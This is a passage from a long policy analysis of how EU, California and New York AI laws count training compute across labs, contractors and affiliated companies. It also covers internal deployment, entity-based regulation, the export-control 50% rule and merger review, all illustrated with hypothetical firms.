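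A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and its quality affects what the other model learns. Developers sometimes generate millions of answers to train a reward model. The Commission exempts this training as well, while Casper and colleagues would include it.

Discarded branches are versions of a model that a developer trains and then abandons. The Forum excludes them, reasoning that nothing from them goes into the final model. The Commission similarly excludes experiments whose only contribution was what people learned from them. Casper and colleagues object that developers often train several versions and choose the best, so the rejected versions are part of the process that produced the chosen one.

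The Commission accepts this reasoning for data but has no matching rule for models. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed the other 90 to find the best ones. A developer that trains ten versions of a model and releases the best also needed the other nine, but it could argue that they only taught its staff something and so their compute needn't count.

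### Open resources and safety work

Casper and colleagues count more compute than the Commission on almost every item, but less for open models. Suppose Lab downloads a free model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and trains it further with 6 × 10^25. The Commission counts both, for a total of 11 × 10^25, because a developer that builds on existing parameters must include the compute used to produce them. California's sentence includes "the original training run" and has no exemption for free models, so it suggests the same total. Casper and colleagues would count only Lab's 6 × 10^25.

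Casper and colleagues give two reasons for exempting free resources. Developers often cannot find out how much compute went into these resources, and because anyone can download them, they add nothing to what is already widely available. The second reason is weaker for a model close to a threshold, since a modest amount of further training can change its abilities substantially. They recognise this and suggest that regulators may want a special rule for open models that have already crossed a threshold.

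Both the Commission and Casper and colleagues exempt safety testing, so a developer doesn't come closer to a legal threshold by examining its model more carefully. The Commission counts safety training, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, because it changes the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues would exempt it if the developer could show that it reduced risks without improving the model's abilities. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because the two effects are hard to separate. The Commission's rule doesn't require anyone to decide what a training run was for. The dispute may involve little compute, since safety training usually takes far less than pre-training.

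### Partnerships and purchases

Casper and colleagues define a developer as the entity that creates a model, and say it can include several legal entities "in formal partnership". They want to stop companies from splitting one project among themselves to keep each part below a threshold.

Casper and colleagues need this definition because they exempt open resources. Without it, Sister could train a half-finished model and publish it for Lab to download and complete. Sister's compute would then not be counted, because Lab would have obtained a free resource from another company. If the two companies had agreed on this plan in a contract, Casper and colleagues would treat them as one developer. They also suggest that regulators count anything the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for instance within the previous six months, though a company could still avoid that rule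 by waiting seven months.

The definition depends on an agreement, not on ownership. Lab and Sister have the same owner, but Casper and colleagues don't discuss companies that cooperate on their parent company's instructions, without a contract. Laws have their own tests for treating related companies as one developer.

Under Casper and colleagues' principles, purchases count even when the seller is not a partner. Lab may not know how many operations another company's model performed to answer its queries. They would then let Lab make a reasonable estimate from what it knows about the service and from the market price of compute, much as accountants estimate the "fair value" of an asset that has no exact price.

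Suppose Contractor paid $60 million for answers from another company's model and turned them into training data for Lab. If all of that money went to renting H100s at $2 an hour, it bought 30 million chip-hours. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would perform about 4.3 × 10^25 operations. If half the price was profit and overheads, the estimate falls to about 2.1 × 10^25. A developer close to a threshold has a reason to prefer the lower estimate, so Casper and colleagues would require an itemised account that auditors can check.

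They would also set a separate threshold for cost. Lab knows what it paid for a service even when it cannot know how much compute the service used. A cost threshold would also capture data that Contractor's staff wrote by hand, which takes no compute but can be expensive. However, their definition of development excludes human labour, so it is unclear whether examples written by Lab's own employees would count the same way as examples Lab bought.

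### DeepSeek's account of its own costs

Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 to show how a narrow count can mislead. DeepSeek reported a training cost of less than $6 million, but that figure did not include the cost of training a stronger model in its R1 series, from which V3 had learned some of its reasoning. Casper and colleagues conclude that the true cost was "much greater".

DeepSeek's report partly supports them. The exact figure was $5.576 million, for 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, and preparing the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000. Post-training, which included the distillation from R1, took only 5,000 hours, or about $10,000. That would be a very low price for the reasoning ability V3 gained, but it leaves out the cost of training R1, the teacher model.

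DeepSeek stated in its report that the $5.576 million is the cost of the "official training" only, and excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. Readers who took it as the full cost of developing V3 overlooked that statement. DeepSeek did not list the teacher model among the exclusions.

The teacher is also a weaker example than it first seems. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3's base model, which is V3 as it stood after pre-training. If V3's teacher was made the same way, most of the teacher's compute was V3's own pre-training, and adding the full compute of both models would count that pre-training twice.

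Only the teacher's further training would add compute that hasn't already been counted. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early model in the series, used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model. Even at that rate, the teacher would add only about $1.1 million to V3's cost and raise V3's training compute from 3.3 to about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, still well below the EU's threshold. If the true cost was much greater than $6 million, earlier research and failed experiments are more likely than the teacher to explain the difference, and DeepSeek's report gives no figure for those. The current version of the R1 paper lists R1's cost in a supplement, so the complaint that DeepSeek never reported it is out of date.

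The case does show that a rule for counting teachers' compute has to handle teachers and students built on the same base model. For models made by merging others, which raise a similar problem, Erben and colleagues propose counting the compute for a common base once, then adding the compute unique to each model. Applied to DeepSeek, this would include the teacher's compute without counting V3's pre-training twice.

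### Three totals for one model

Suppose Lab's model involved the work below, in units of 10^25 FLOP. Sister used its 5 units to train the teacher, which shares no earlier training with Lab's model.

| Work | Compute | Frontier Model Forum; SB 53, read narrowly | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's training | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Lab's reward models | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
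| Lab's discarded branches | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Contractor's private synthetic data | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Sister's teacher model | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **15.5** | **6** | **9** | **15.5** |
| **Above 10^26 (10 units)?** | | **No** | **No** | **Yes** |

All three totals are above 10^25, so Lab's model would exceed the EU's threshold under any of these rules. The choice of rule matters only when a threshold lies between the totals, as California's does here. For a model trained with a tenth of the compute, the totals would be 0.6, 0.9 and 1.55 units, and the choice of rule would decide its status in Europe instead.

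Under these rules, whether compute counts depends mainly on the kind of work it was used for, rather than on which company did the work. If Lab had trained the teacher and generated the data itself, the Forum's total would still be 6 and the Commission's would still be 9. Which company did the work matters more for finding out the numbers, because Lab has its own records but must ask Contractor and Sister for theirs.

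The figure of 15.5 assumes that Lab and Sister have a formal partnership to make the model. If Sister instead sold Lab access to the teacher, as it might to any customer, Casper and colleagues would have Lab estimate the compute behind its queries rather than add the teacher's whole training. The total would then be 10.5 units plus the compute behind the queries, which is only just above California's line.

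California's figure is the least certain of the four, because "shall include" lists what must be in the total without ruling out other things. If a regulator or court added only Contractor's data, the total would be 9 units, still below the threshold. Adding only the teacher would bring it to 11, and adding everything except the teacher would bring it to 10.5. Either total would make the model a frontier model.

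The law also has no rule for work by other firms. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used" or intends to use to train the model. Lab plainly used the 6 units of its own training, even on rented machines. It is debatable whether Lab also "used" the 3 units of computing that Contractor did on its behalf. The same question arises when a company modifies a free model. The original training run counts toward the model's total, but the company may not have "used" that compute.

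The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30% of the reported number, so the true value behind the middle figure of 9 units could be anywhere from 6.3 to 11.7. That range includes California's line, so the model could fall on either side of it. The margin would not change the result for the other two totals, because 6 units could be at most 7.8, which is below the line, and 15.5 could be no less than about 10.9, which is above it. California's law has no error margin, so a state that adopted the Commission's way of counting would have to decide how to treat a developer whose best estimate falls just below the line.

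Contractor's share alone could cause this problem. If the only evidence for that share is the $60 million Contractor paid for another model's answers, the estimate is 2.1 to 4.3 units. The Commission's total is then between 8.1 and 10.3 units, even if Lab knows its own training compute exactly.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that existing threshold rules rely on developers' self-reported figures, and that no jurisdiction has an independent technical means of checking them. An inspector with full access to Lab could compare its training logs with the size of its model and dataset. But checking the compute used to generate the synthetic data would require records from Contractor, and perhaps from the company whose model Contractor paid to use.

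## When do AI laws count related companies as one developer?

California and New York add up the revenue of related companies to decide which developers have the heaviest duties, but neither state clearly does the same for computing power. A group could therefore train a model above both states' thresholds without any of its companies meeting the definition of a frontier developer. The European Union avoids most of this problem by applying its threshold to the model and making one "provider" responsible for it, though it can be hard to tell which company is the provider.

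### Whose revenue counts

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments aligned several key definitions with California's SB 53, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

Both laws define a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that "together with its affiliates" had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. "Affiliate" has its usual company-law meaning, which the text of SB 53 on the legal site CounselStack gives as "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another. Control can be indirect, so Parent would still be Lab's affiliate if a holding company sat between them. Lab's affiliates are therefore Parent and Sister, but not Cloud, Contractor or Reseller. Neither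 law defines "control" in its list of definitions.

Suppose Lab earned $80 million last year and the rest of Parent's group earned $2 billion. If Lab trains a frontier model, the group's revenue makes Lab a large frontier developer. An independent start-up with the same model and revenue would be an ordinary frontier developer. In New York, both would have to publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Only Lab would also have to register with the state, publish a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The law's main civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, apply only to large developers.

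Adding up related companies' revenues can count the same money twice. Suppose instead that Lab earned $150 million and Sister earned $400 million, of which $100 million was rent from Lab, and that Parent earned nothing itself. Their revenues add up to $550 million, but only $450 million came from outside the group. Accountants normally remove sales between related companies when preparing a group's combined accounts. The state laws refer to the gross revenues that the companies "collectively had", but don't specify whether to remove internal sales. This makes no difference for a group as large as Google's, but it could change a smaller group's status.

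### A frontier model with no frontier developer

The compute test does not mention affiliates. A frontier developer is a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations to do so. In New York's law, the word "affiliates" appears only once outside its own definition, in the revenue test.

Suppose Sister pre-trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and hands it to Lab, which trains it further with 6 × 10^25. The total is 11 × 10^25, so the result is a frontier model. But on a narrow reading of the definition, neither company is a frontier developer, because neither used enough operations by itself. The revenue test doesn't apply either, because it covers only companies that are already frontier developers.

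The outcome depends on how the group divides the work (compute in units of 10^25 operations):

| Arrangement | Compute per model | Most used by one company | Result on a narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab does all the training on Sister's machines | 11 | 11 | Lab is a large frontier developer |
| Sister starts the model and Lab finishes it | 11 | 6 | A frontier model, but no frontier developer |
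| Sister trains a teacher model and Lab trains a student | 5 and 6 | 6 | No frontier model, unless the teacher's compute counts toward the student |

The wording favours the narrow reading. Legislators included "together with its affiliates" in the revenue test but not in the compute test, which is in the same list of definitions, so a court may well treat the difference as deliberate. But a law meant to make frontier models more transparent works badly if some of those models can have no responsible developer.

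A regulator could also argue that one company used all the compute. The definition includes a person who "initiated the training", so if Lab planned the whole run and had Sister carry out the first part, Lab arguably used Sister's 5 units as well as its own 6. Parent might also meet the definition if it directed both companies, although company law normally treats a subsidiary's actions as the subsidiary's own.

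New York's law offers another way to count related companies together, because its definition of "person" includes a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert". Lab and Sister may well be such a group if they build one model to a shared plan. The group would then have used 11 × 10^25 operations, enough to make it a frontier developer.

Whether companies act in concert doesn't depend on who owns them. SpaceXAI and Cursor arguably acted in concert when they built Grok 4.5, before they had the same owner. Two companies with the same parent probably don't act in concert if they train separate models for their own purposes. But New York's law doesn't define "in concert" or specify which member of a group must file reports and pay penalties. California's law doesn't define "person", so a court there would have to find the meaning elsewhere in state law.

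A court ruling or official guidance would outweigh these readings of the statutory text. The California Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027 on whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Its call for public comments, which closed in June 2026, quotes the definitions without interpreting "person". In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can issue rules to implement the law. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a guide for companies, advises developers to record their computing assumptions and their affiliates' revenue as separate items. That advice is consistent with the narrow reading but doesn't confirm it.

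California's review could close the gap by adding affiliates to the compute test. The department has to consider whether companies can tell in advance that a definition covers them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can check the result. Including affiliates would make Lab's assessment harder, because Lab would need to know how much compute Sister had used on the model. But it could make an outsider's check easier, because an inspector would no longer have to work out which company in the group had run which part of the training. The change would not help when the partner is an unrelated company, a case that New York's wording may cover.

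The gap matters mainly for models close to the threshold. A group training a model with 10^27 operations would have to divide the work among at least ten companies to keep each one below 10^26.

### What New York's ownership disclosure would reveal

A regulator must know that two companies exist before it can ask whether they acted together. New York requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement that identifies some of their owners, and to renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. A developer that fails to file, or files false information and doesn't correct it, can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

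If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, the developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, along with people who held such a stake in the previous five years. If either company is publicly traded, the developer must list those who own 50% or more. A subsidiary of a listed company could meet both conditions because it is itself closely held, and the text doesn't specify which rule takes priority.

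Lab would have to name Parent under either rule, because Parent owns all of it. It would not have to name Sister, which owns no part of Lab, even if Sister had trained half the model. It would not have to name Cloud or Contractor either. The statement therefore shows who owns a developer, but not which other companies belong to the same owner or which firms help make its models. A listed developer would not have to name a cloud company that held a 15% stake in it, even if the developer also rented most of its machines from that company.

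The office can fill some of these gaps without a new law. It sets the form of the statement and can require additional information, so it could ask developers to list their affiliates and the companies that took part in training. It must publish the names of the developers that have filed. The law excludes their contact details from publication and doesn't clearly require the office to publish who owns the developers.

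New York's law is also limited to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. If Lab trained a frontier model elsewhere and Sister ran it in a New York data centre, the law could apply to Lab because of Sister's work.

### The provider in Europe

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations applies to a model's total training compute, so a group cannot get below it by dividing the work among its companies. The law puts the duties on the model's provider. A provider is a company or other body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark.

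The European Commission's guidelines apply this definition to several arrangements. A company that has another company develop a model for it, and then releases that model, is the provider. Lab would therefore be the provider of a model that Sister or Contractor trained for it. A website that only hosts a model for download is not its provider. When a consortium has its members or others develop a model for it, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself.

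None of these examples involves companies with a common owner. Under the general definition, the name on the product matters more than who owns the machines. If Lab develops a model for Parent and Parent releases it under its own name, Parent is probably the provider. If Lab released the model under its own name instead, Lab would be the provider. So a group can influence which of its companies has the duties but, unlike under the narrow reading of the American laws, some company still has them.

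The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The Commission expects the provider to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins and to report it to two significant figures. If Sister will do part of the training and Contractor will generate data, Lab needs their plans before it can make that estimate.

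Suppose Lab supplies a model to Sister outside the EU, and Sister builds it into a product that it sells in the EU. The Commission would treat Lab as the model's provider unless Lab had clearly ruled out use of the model on the EU market, including as part of other products. If Lab had ruled this out, Sister would become the provider. Two sister companies could therefore move the provider's duties from one to the other through a clause in their agreement.

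The company that counts as a model's provider also has to answer the authorities. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission can require the provider to supply documents and other information, and can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient.

The EU does treat related companies together when deciding which authority supervises certain AI systems. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July, gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising many AI systems whose underlying model comes from the same provider, or from a provider in the same "undertaking", which in EU law is a business that can consist of several companies. If Sister builds a chatbot on Lab's model, the AI Office can therefore supervise both companies. Without this rule, a national authority would have been responsible for the chatbot.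 Exceptions include systems used by police and systems in products that already have their own safety laws. The change affects only which authority supervises and enforces the rules, so it doesn't turn Lab and Sister into one provider or add their compute together.

### When another company changes the model

A company that buys or downloads a model may train it further and change it so much that the original provider can no longer assess its risks. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects what the model can do, how general it is, or the systemic risk it poses. As a rough test, the company becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

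Under the Commission's counting rules, Lab's model in the earlier example took 9 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold for becoming a provider by modifying it would be 3 × 10^25. Reseller would stay below that threshold if it trained the model further with 1 × 10^25 operations, but would become a provider if it used 4 × 10^25. Because Lab's model is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, Reseller would then have the duties that apply to such models, though its technical documentation would only have to cover the changes.

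Reseller may not know how much compute Lab used. If it can't reasonably be expected to know and can't estimate the figure, the Commission replaces it with a legal threshold:

| What the modifier knows about the original | Compute above which it becomes a provider |
|---|---|
| Its training compute | One third of that figure |
| Only that it has systemic risk | One third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 |
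| Only that it is a general-purpose model without systemic risk | One third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 |

For Lab's model, the fallback is one-ninth of the line based on the true figure. Reseller's modification of 1 × 10^25 operations would make it a provider if Lab kept its compute secret, but not if Lab disclosed it. Lab's decision about what to publish can therefore create duties for a company it doesn't own. A modifier would have good reason to ask for the compute figure in its contract.

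The test applies only to a modifier that is separate from the original provider and isn't acting on its behalf. If Sister fine-tunes the model on Lab's instructions, the Commission treats the work as part of the same model's development, and Lab remains responsible. If Sister does it for its own business, it could become a provider like any outside firm, even though Parent owns both companies. The Commission decides case by case who made a modification, and control of the model's weights (its parameters) may be an important factor. For example, if Reseller sends its data to a service where Lab does the fine-tuning and keeps the weights, the Commission might regard Lab as the modifier, even though Reseller chose the data and paid for the work.

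The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the one-third threshold, and says the rule prepares for a time when companies use more compute to modify models. Some dangerous changes, such as undoing a model's training to refuse harmful requests, can take far less compute. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still find that a smaller modification significantly changed the model's risk. The guidelines also don't explain what happens if several companies modify a model one after another, each staying below one third.

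### Is a sister company's use internal?

Developers use their most capable models themselves, sometimes before anyone else has access. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examine how American and European rules cover this internal use. They argue that it can carry more risk than a public release, because staff may use versions without the usual refusals and give those models access to company code or the ability to start training runs. The public also learns much less about internal use, because it doesn't generate the complaints, press coverage and independent research that a released model attracts.

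Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as use "exclusively within the developing organization". That definition works for a stand-alone company, but it leaves open whether the "organization" is Lab alone or Parent's whole group.

The state laws have the same difficulty, because neither law's list of definitions includes "third party" or "internal". Both laws require a developer to publish a transparency report before deploying a model, which they define as making it available to a "third party". The confidential summaries that large developers send the state, normally every three months, cover risks from "internal use".

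Suppose Lab gives Sister an unreleased model, which Sister uses to write software for its cloud business. If Sister is a third party, Lab has deployed the model and must publish a report. If Sister's use is internal, Lab reports on the risk privately. The group might also claim that neither duty applies, because Sister shares an owner with Lab and so isn't a third party, but is a separate company and so isn't internal to Lab.

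The group would struggle to defend that claim consistently. If it treats Lab and Sister as separate persons so that their compute is counted separately, it has little basis to object when a regulator treats Sister as a third party to Lab. If it instead says they are one organisation, Sister's use is internal and belongs in Lab's summaries.

Under both laws, giving access to a model mainly for "developing or evaluating the frontier model" does not count as deployment. Lab can therefore let Contractor test an unreleased model without deploying it. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies if Contractor uses the model to write training data for Lab's next one, because that work develops a different model. If Contractor uses the unreleased model to serve its own customers, Lab has deployed it. Even where the exclusion applies, it is uncertain whether Lab's summaries of internal use must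 cover work on Contractor's premises.

Both laws also require a large developer to review its risk assessments before it decides to use a model "extensively internally". Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of users, the length of time or how much the company relies on the results. If many subsidiaries each used a model a little, the group could argue that no single company used it extensively, even though the group as a whole did.

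Models used internally can also change with no clear point at which to reassess them. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day through February. By March it may have quite different abilities, yet no new disclosure is due if the company's own criteria class each change as minor. The company may also make several versions for different purposes. If Sister develops its own version of Lab's model, Lab may not know about changes that its summary is supposed to cover. The states receive only summaries, without the underlying test results, and cannot independently check the summaries.

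Europe's rules depend less on whether use is internal or external. The European Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. If Sister relied on Lab's model to run its European cloud service, the model could be on the market whether or not Sister was part of the same organisation. It is less clear whether the rules cover a model that Lab uses only to speed up its own research. Kwon and Casper argue that EU law may still apply when a company builds the model into a system for its own use, but they note that important parts of this interpretation are untested.

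The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, defines deployment as releasing a model, or giving access to it, "outside the custody of the developer". If Sister's staff used a model that stayed on Lab's machines, it is debatable whether that would count as access outside Lab's custody. The bill would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights from developers of advanced systems, including systems that they never release. But Kwon and Casper observe that officials would first have to know which companies to ask, and they would have little reason to suspect that a model exists if it stays inside a company. A federal definition could also affect California's, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend that California match any definition in federal law that is consistent with the purposes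 of SB 53.

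## How much ownership or control should make two companies one?

The American state laws apply only to a developer that has trained a large enough model, so a corporate group can dispute which of its companies used the compute. A law could avoid that dispute by covering developers based on their size. But a developer's size depends on which companies count as part of it, so the law would need a clear test for when to treat several companies as one.

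### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose a law of this kind for the United States. Their sample wording covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, counting only work towards general-purpose models. They offer the wording as an illustration and say that a legislature could choose a different sum or count only spending on compute.

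They think training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. It would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed that year. Compute is also hard to define. Some of their examples, such as synthetic data and failed training runs, are familiar from the counting rules, but others are newer. A model might keep learning while people use it, or a developer might use a regulated model to design a more efficient one, then train the new model with too little compute for the law to cover it. With a spending threshold, lawmakers don't have to settle these cases.

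A threshold based on dangerous abilities would have a different problem, because developers would have a reason not to look for them.

Some risks don't come from any single model. A foreign government could steal a valuable training method, or an employee could sabotage a safety system. A developer might own a powerful autonomous model with no knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model with that knowledge, and the two could be more dangerous together than either is alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, regulators can approve medicines one at a time because a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

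Under their proposal, a developer might report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in any of its models, so nobody would have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. This would help with the system Kwon and Casper describe, which its developer fine-tunes every day.

Dangerous abilities may eventually spread to companies that spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that the law they propose wouldn't reach those companies and that they have no very good answer to this. They also consider combining tests, such as a law for companies that have both trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and spent a certain amount. California and New York already combine a compute test with a revenue test.

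### Splitting the spending

Suppose Lab spends $700 million a year on AI research, and Sister spends $500 million training teacher models for Lab. The group spends $1.2 billion on one research programme, but neither company passes the $1 billion threshold.

Lab's purchases from outside firms are less of a problem, because its payments to Contractor or Cloud are part of its own research spending. The cost threshold that Casper and colleagues suggest would also include these payments.

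Payments within the group are less reliable, because Parent can decide what Sister charges. If $300 million of Lab's spending is rent for Sister's machines, Parent could have Sister lower the rent to $100 million, and Lab's spending would fall to $500 million with no change in its research. A law that added up the group's spending would have to replace such payments with the real cost of running the machines.

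As with compute, splitting into several companies is practical only for groups close to the threshold. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, by You's estimate. Even if only half of that went to research, Anthropic would need about twenty companies to stay below the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give a similar reply to the objection. They expect that an attempt to hide a frontier AI company would be obvious, because so few companies can claim to be at the frontier. They add that American law already has ways to deal with companies that split themselves up in bad faith, and name four.

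### Four tests from existing law

Veil piercing allows a court to disregard the separation between a company and its owner. Courts reserve it for serious abuse, usually when the owner has used the company for fraud or treated its money as their own. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, a man had divided a taxi business among ten companies, each with two cabs. New York's highest court refused to hold him personally liable on the facts first alleged, because the law allows people to set up companies to limit their liability. Courts would probably not apply the doctrine to a group that splits its research but keeps proper accounts, and they would be even less likely to apply it to Cloud, which doesn't own Lab.

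In substantive consolidation, a bankruptcy court pools the assets and debts of related companies, for instance when their accounts are too entangled to separate. It is another exceptional remedy, and the appeals court in *In re Owens Corning* (2005) rejected it. The doctrine exists to divide a failed group's property among its creditors, so it is a poor model for supervising a working lab. It also would not cover a partner that keeps its own accounts.

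The integrated enterprise test, from labour law, suits a spending threshold much better. It treats separate companies as a single employer if their operations, management, labour relations and ownership are sufficiently connected. In the 1965 case that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, the US Supreme Court used it to add up the receipts of related radio stations, and the total passed the federal labour board's threshold for taking on cases. Lab and Sister would probably meet a version of this test if the same managers directed their research. Lab and Cloud share some operations, but they probably wouldn't meet it because they have different owners and managers.

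Banking law has the widest test of the four. A company controls a bank if it holds at least 25% of any class of voting shares, chooses most of the directors, or has a controlling influence over the bank's management or policies. The Federal Reserve can also presume control from a smaller stake if the investor has other ties to the bank, such as board seats or extensive business with it. An investor with such ties most closely resembles a cloud company that both invests in a lab and supplies its computing power.

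Only the banking test is much use for a lab with outside partners. The other three mainly apply to companies that already share an owner, and two of them require something close to abuse or financial chaos. Partnerships between labs and cloud companies usually have ordinary commercial purposes, so a test for bad faith would miss them. But the banking test depends on a supervisor that can inspect contracts and decide doubtful cases. Without one, developers would have to guess whether a partnership had made them part of a larger company.

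### The 50% rule in export controls

The United States has adopted a much simpler test in its export controls, though that test is not currently in force. The Entity List names foreign organisations that need special permission to receive certain American goods and technology. Until September 2025, its restrictions followed a "legally distinct" standard, under which they applied to a listed company's branches in the same country but not to a separately registered subsidiary, unless the list named the subsidiary too.

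An exporter could apply this standard by searching a list of names, but a restricted company could get around it by founding another company. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security repeatedly had to issue new rules to add such companies to the list, according to its *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025).

The 2025 Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September. It extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which restricted companies hold at least 50%, directly or through other companies. Stakes held by several restricted companies in the same business count together. The rule does not cover American companies, even those with a restricted majority owner, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* points out.

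The test is based on the US Treasury's test for financial sanctions, but it combines more kinds of owner. According to Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025), a 30% stake held by a company on the Entity List and a 20% stake held by one on a separate list of military users would together meet the 50% threshold. The strictest owner's restrictions then apply to the whole company, however small that owner's stake. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb gives the example of a company owned 45% by a military user and 10% by an Entity List company, which would face the broader Entity List restrictions.

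The rule operated for only six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025. In return, China suspended its restrictions on rare-earth exports, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). The Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published on 9 November 2026, extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The agency has not withdrawn or changed the rule, so the rule will return after that date unless the agency acts again, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains.

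The suspension was part of a trade deal, so it is not evidence that the 50% test failed. But the test was in force for only six weeks, which was too short to learn whether it would stop restricted companies from using new ones to get around the restrictions.

### Indirect and combined stakes

Suppose Parent and Cloud are foreign companies on the Entity List. Parent owns 35% of a new company, Venture, and Cloud owns 15%. Venture owns half of Operator, which runs data centres.

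Parent and Cloud together own 50% of Venture, so the rule covers Venture. Venture then counts as a restricted owner itself, and because it owns 50% of Operator, the rule covers Operator too. These are the percentages in the official example. Yet Parent and Cloud ultimately own only a quarter of Operator:

0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25

Lawyers compare this method to a light switch because all of Venture's stake in Operator counts if restricted companies own at least half of Venture, and none of it counts if they own less.

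The same method can let a much larger stake escape. Suppose Cloud sells its shares in Venture and Parent raises its own holding to 49%. Venture now owns 60% of Operator, and Parent owns the other 40% directly. Parent's ultimate share of Operator is:

(0.49 × 0.60) + 0.40 = 0.694

The rule would nevertheless leave Operator out. Venture is just below the threshold, so its 60% isn't counted and only Parent's direct 40% is. Davis Polk bases these figures on the Treasury's approach, which it expects the Commerce Department to follow, though the department's guidance doesn't explicitly say so.

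| Restricted owners' share of Venture | Venture's share of Operator | Parent's direct share of Operator | Restricted owners' ultimate share of Operator | Share that counts | Is Operator covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% + 15% | 50% | 0% | 25% | 50% | Yes |
| 49% | 60% | 40% | 69.4% | 40% | No |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 70% | 100% | Yes |

Parent's holding in Venture rises by one percentage point between the last two rows, and the share of Operator that counts jumps from 40% to 100%. Parent's lawyers can calculate the result before they sign anything, so the rule is predictable but also easy to avoid.

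Outsiders have more trouble with the calculation. An exporter that sends goods to a covered company without a licence can be liable even for an honest mistake. If it knows that a restricted company owns part of its customer but not how much, it must determine the share, apply for a licence or find an exemption. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledges that public information on ownership is often limited, especially for private companies. A regulator that applied a 50% test to AI developers would need ownership records from the companies themselves.

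### Joint ventures between developers

Adding up owners' stakes, as the rule does, could be useful in AI law. Suppose three developers, each large enough for Ball and Ramakrishnan's law to cover it, own a third of a joint venture that spends $900 million a year training a model for all of them. The venture is below the $1 billion threshold, and no owner has half of it. A rule that added up regulated developers' stakes would still cover the venture, because together they own all of it.

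Adding up stakes can assign the same spending to more than one group. If two developers each owned half of the venture, both would meet the 50% threshold, and the $900 million would count towards both groups. Counting it twice does little harm if the aim is to decide which developers have duties, but it would inflate a national total for AI spending.

### What percentages miss

The most important partnerships between AI labs and cloud companies involve stakes well below 50%. *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026) reports that since late 2023 competition authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed eight deals between AI companies and large technology companies, and found that nearly all fell outside merger law.

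Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is the best example. According to Vaithyanathan, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft had a high degree of "material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, had informal access to its governance, was its exclusive supplier of compute, and held an exclusive licence to its intellectual property. But the CMA concluded that this did not amount to control. It gave particular weight to OpenAI's new investors and to a change in the supply contract, under which Microsoft gave up exclusivity in exchange for the right to be offered new work first. Germany's Federal Cartel Office also decided that the partnership was not subject to merger control.

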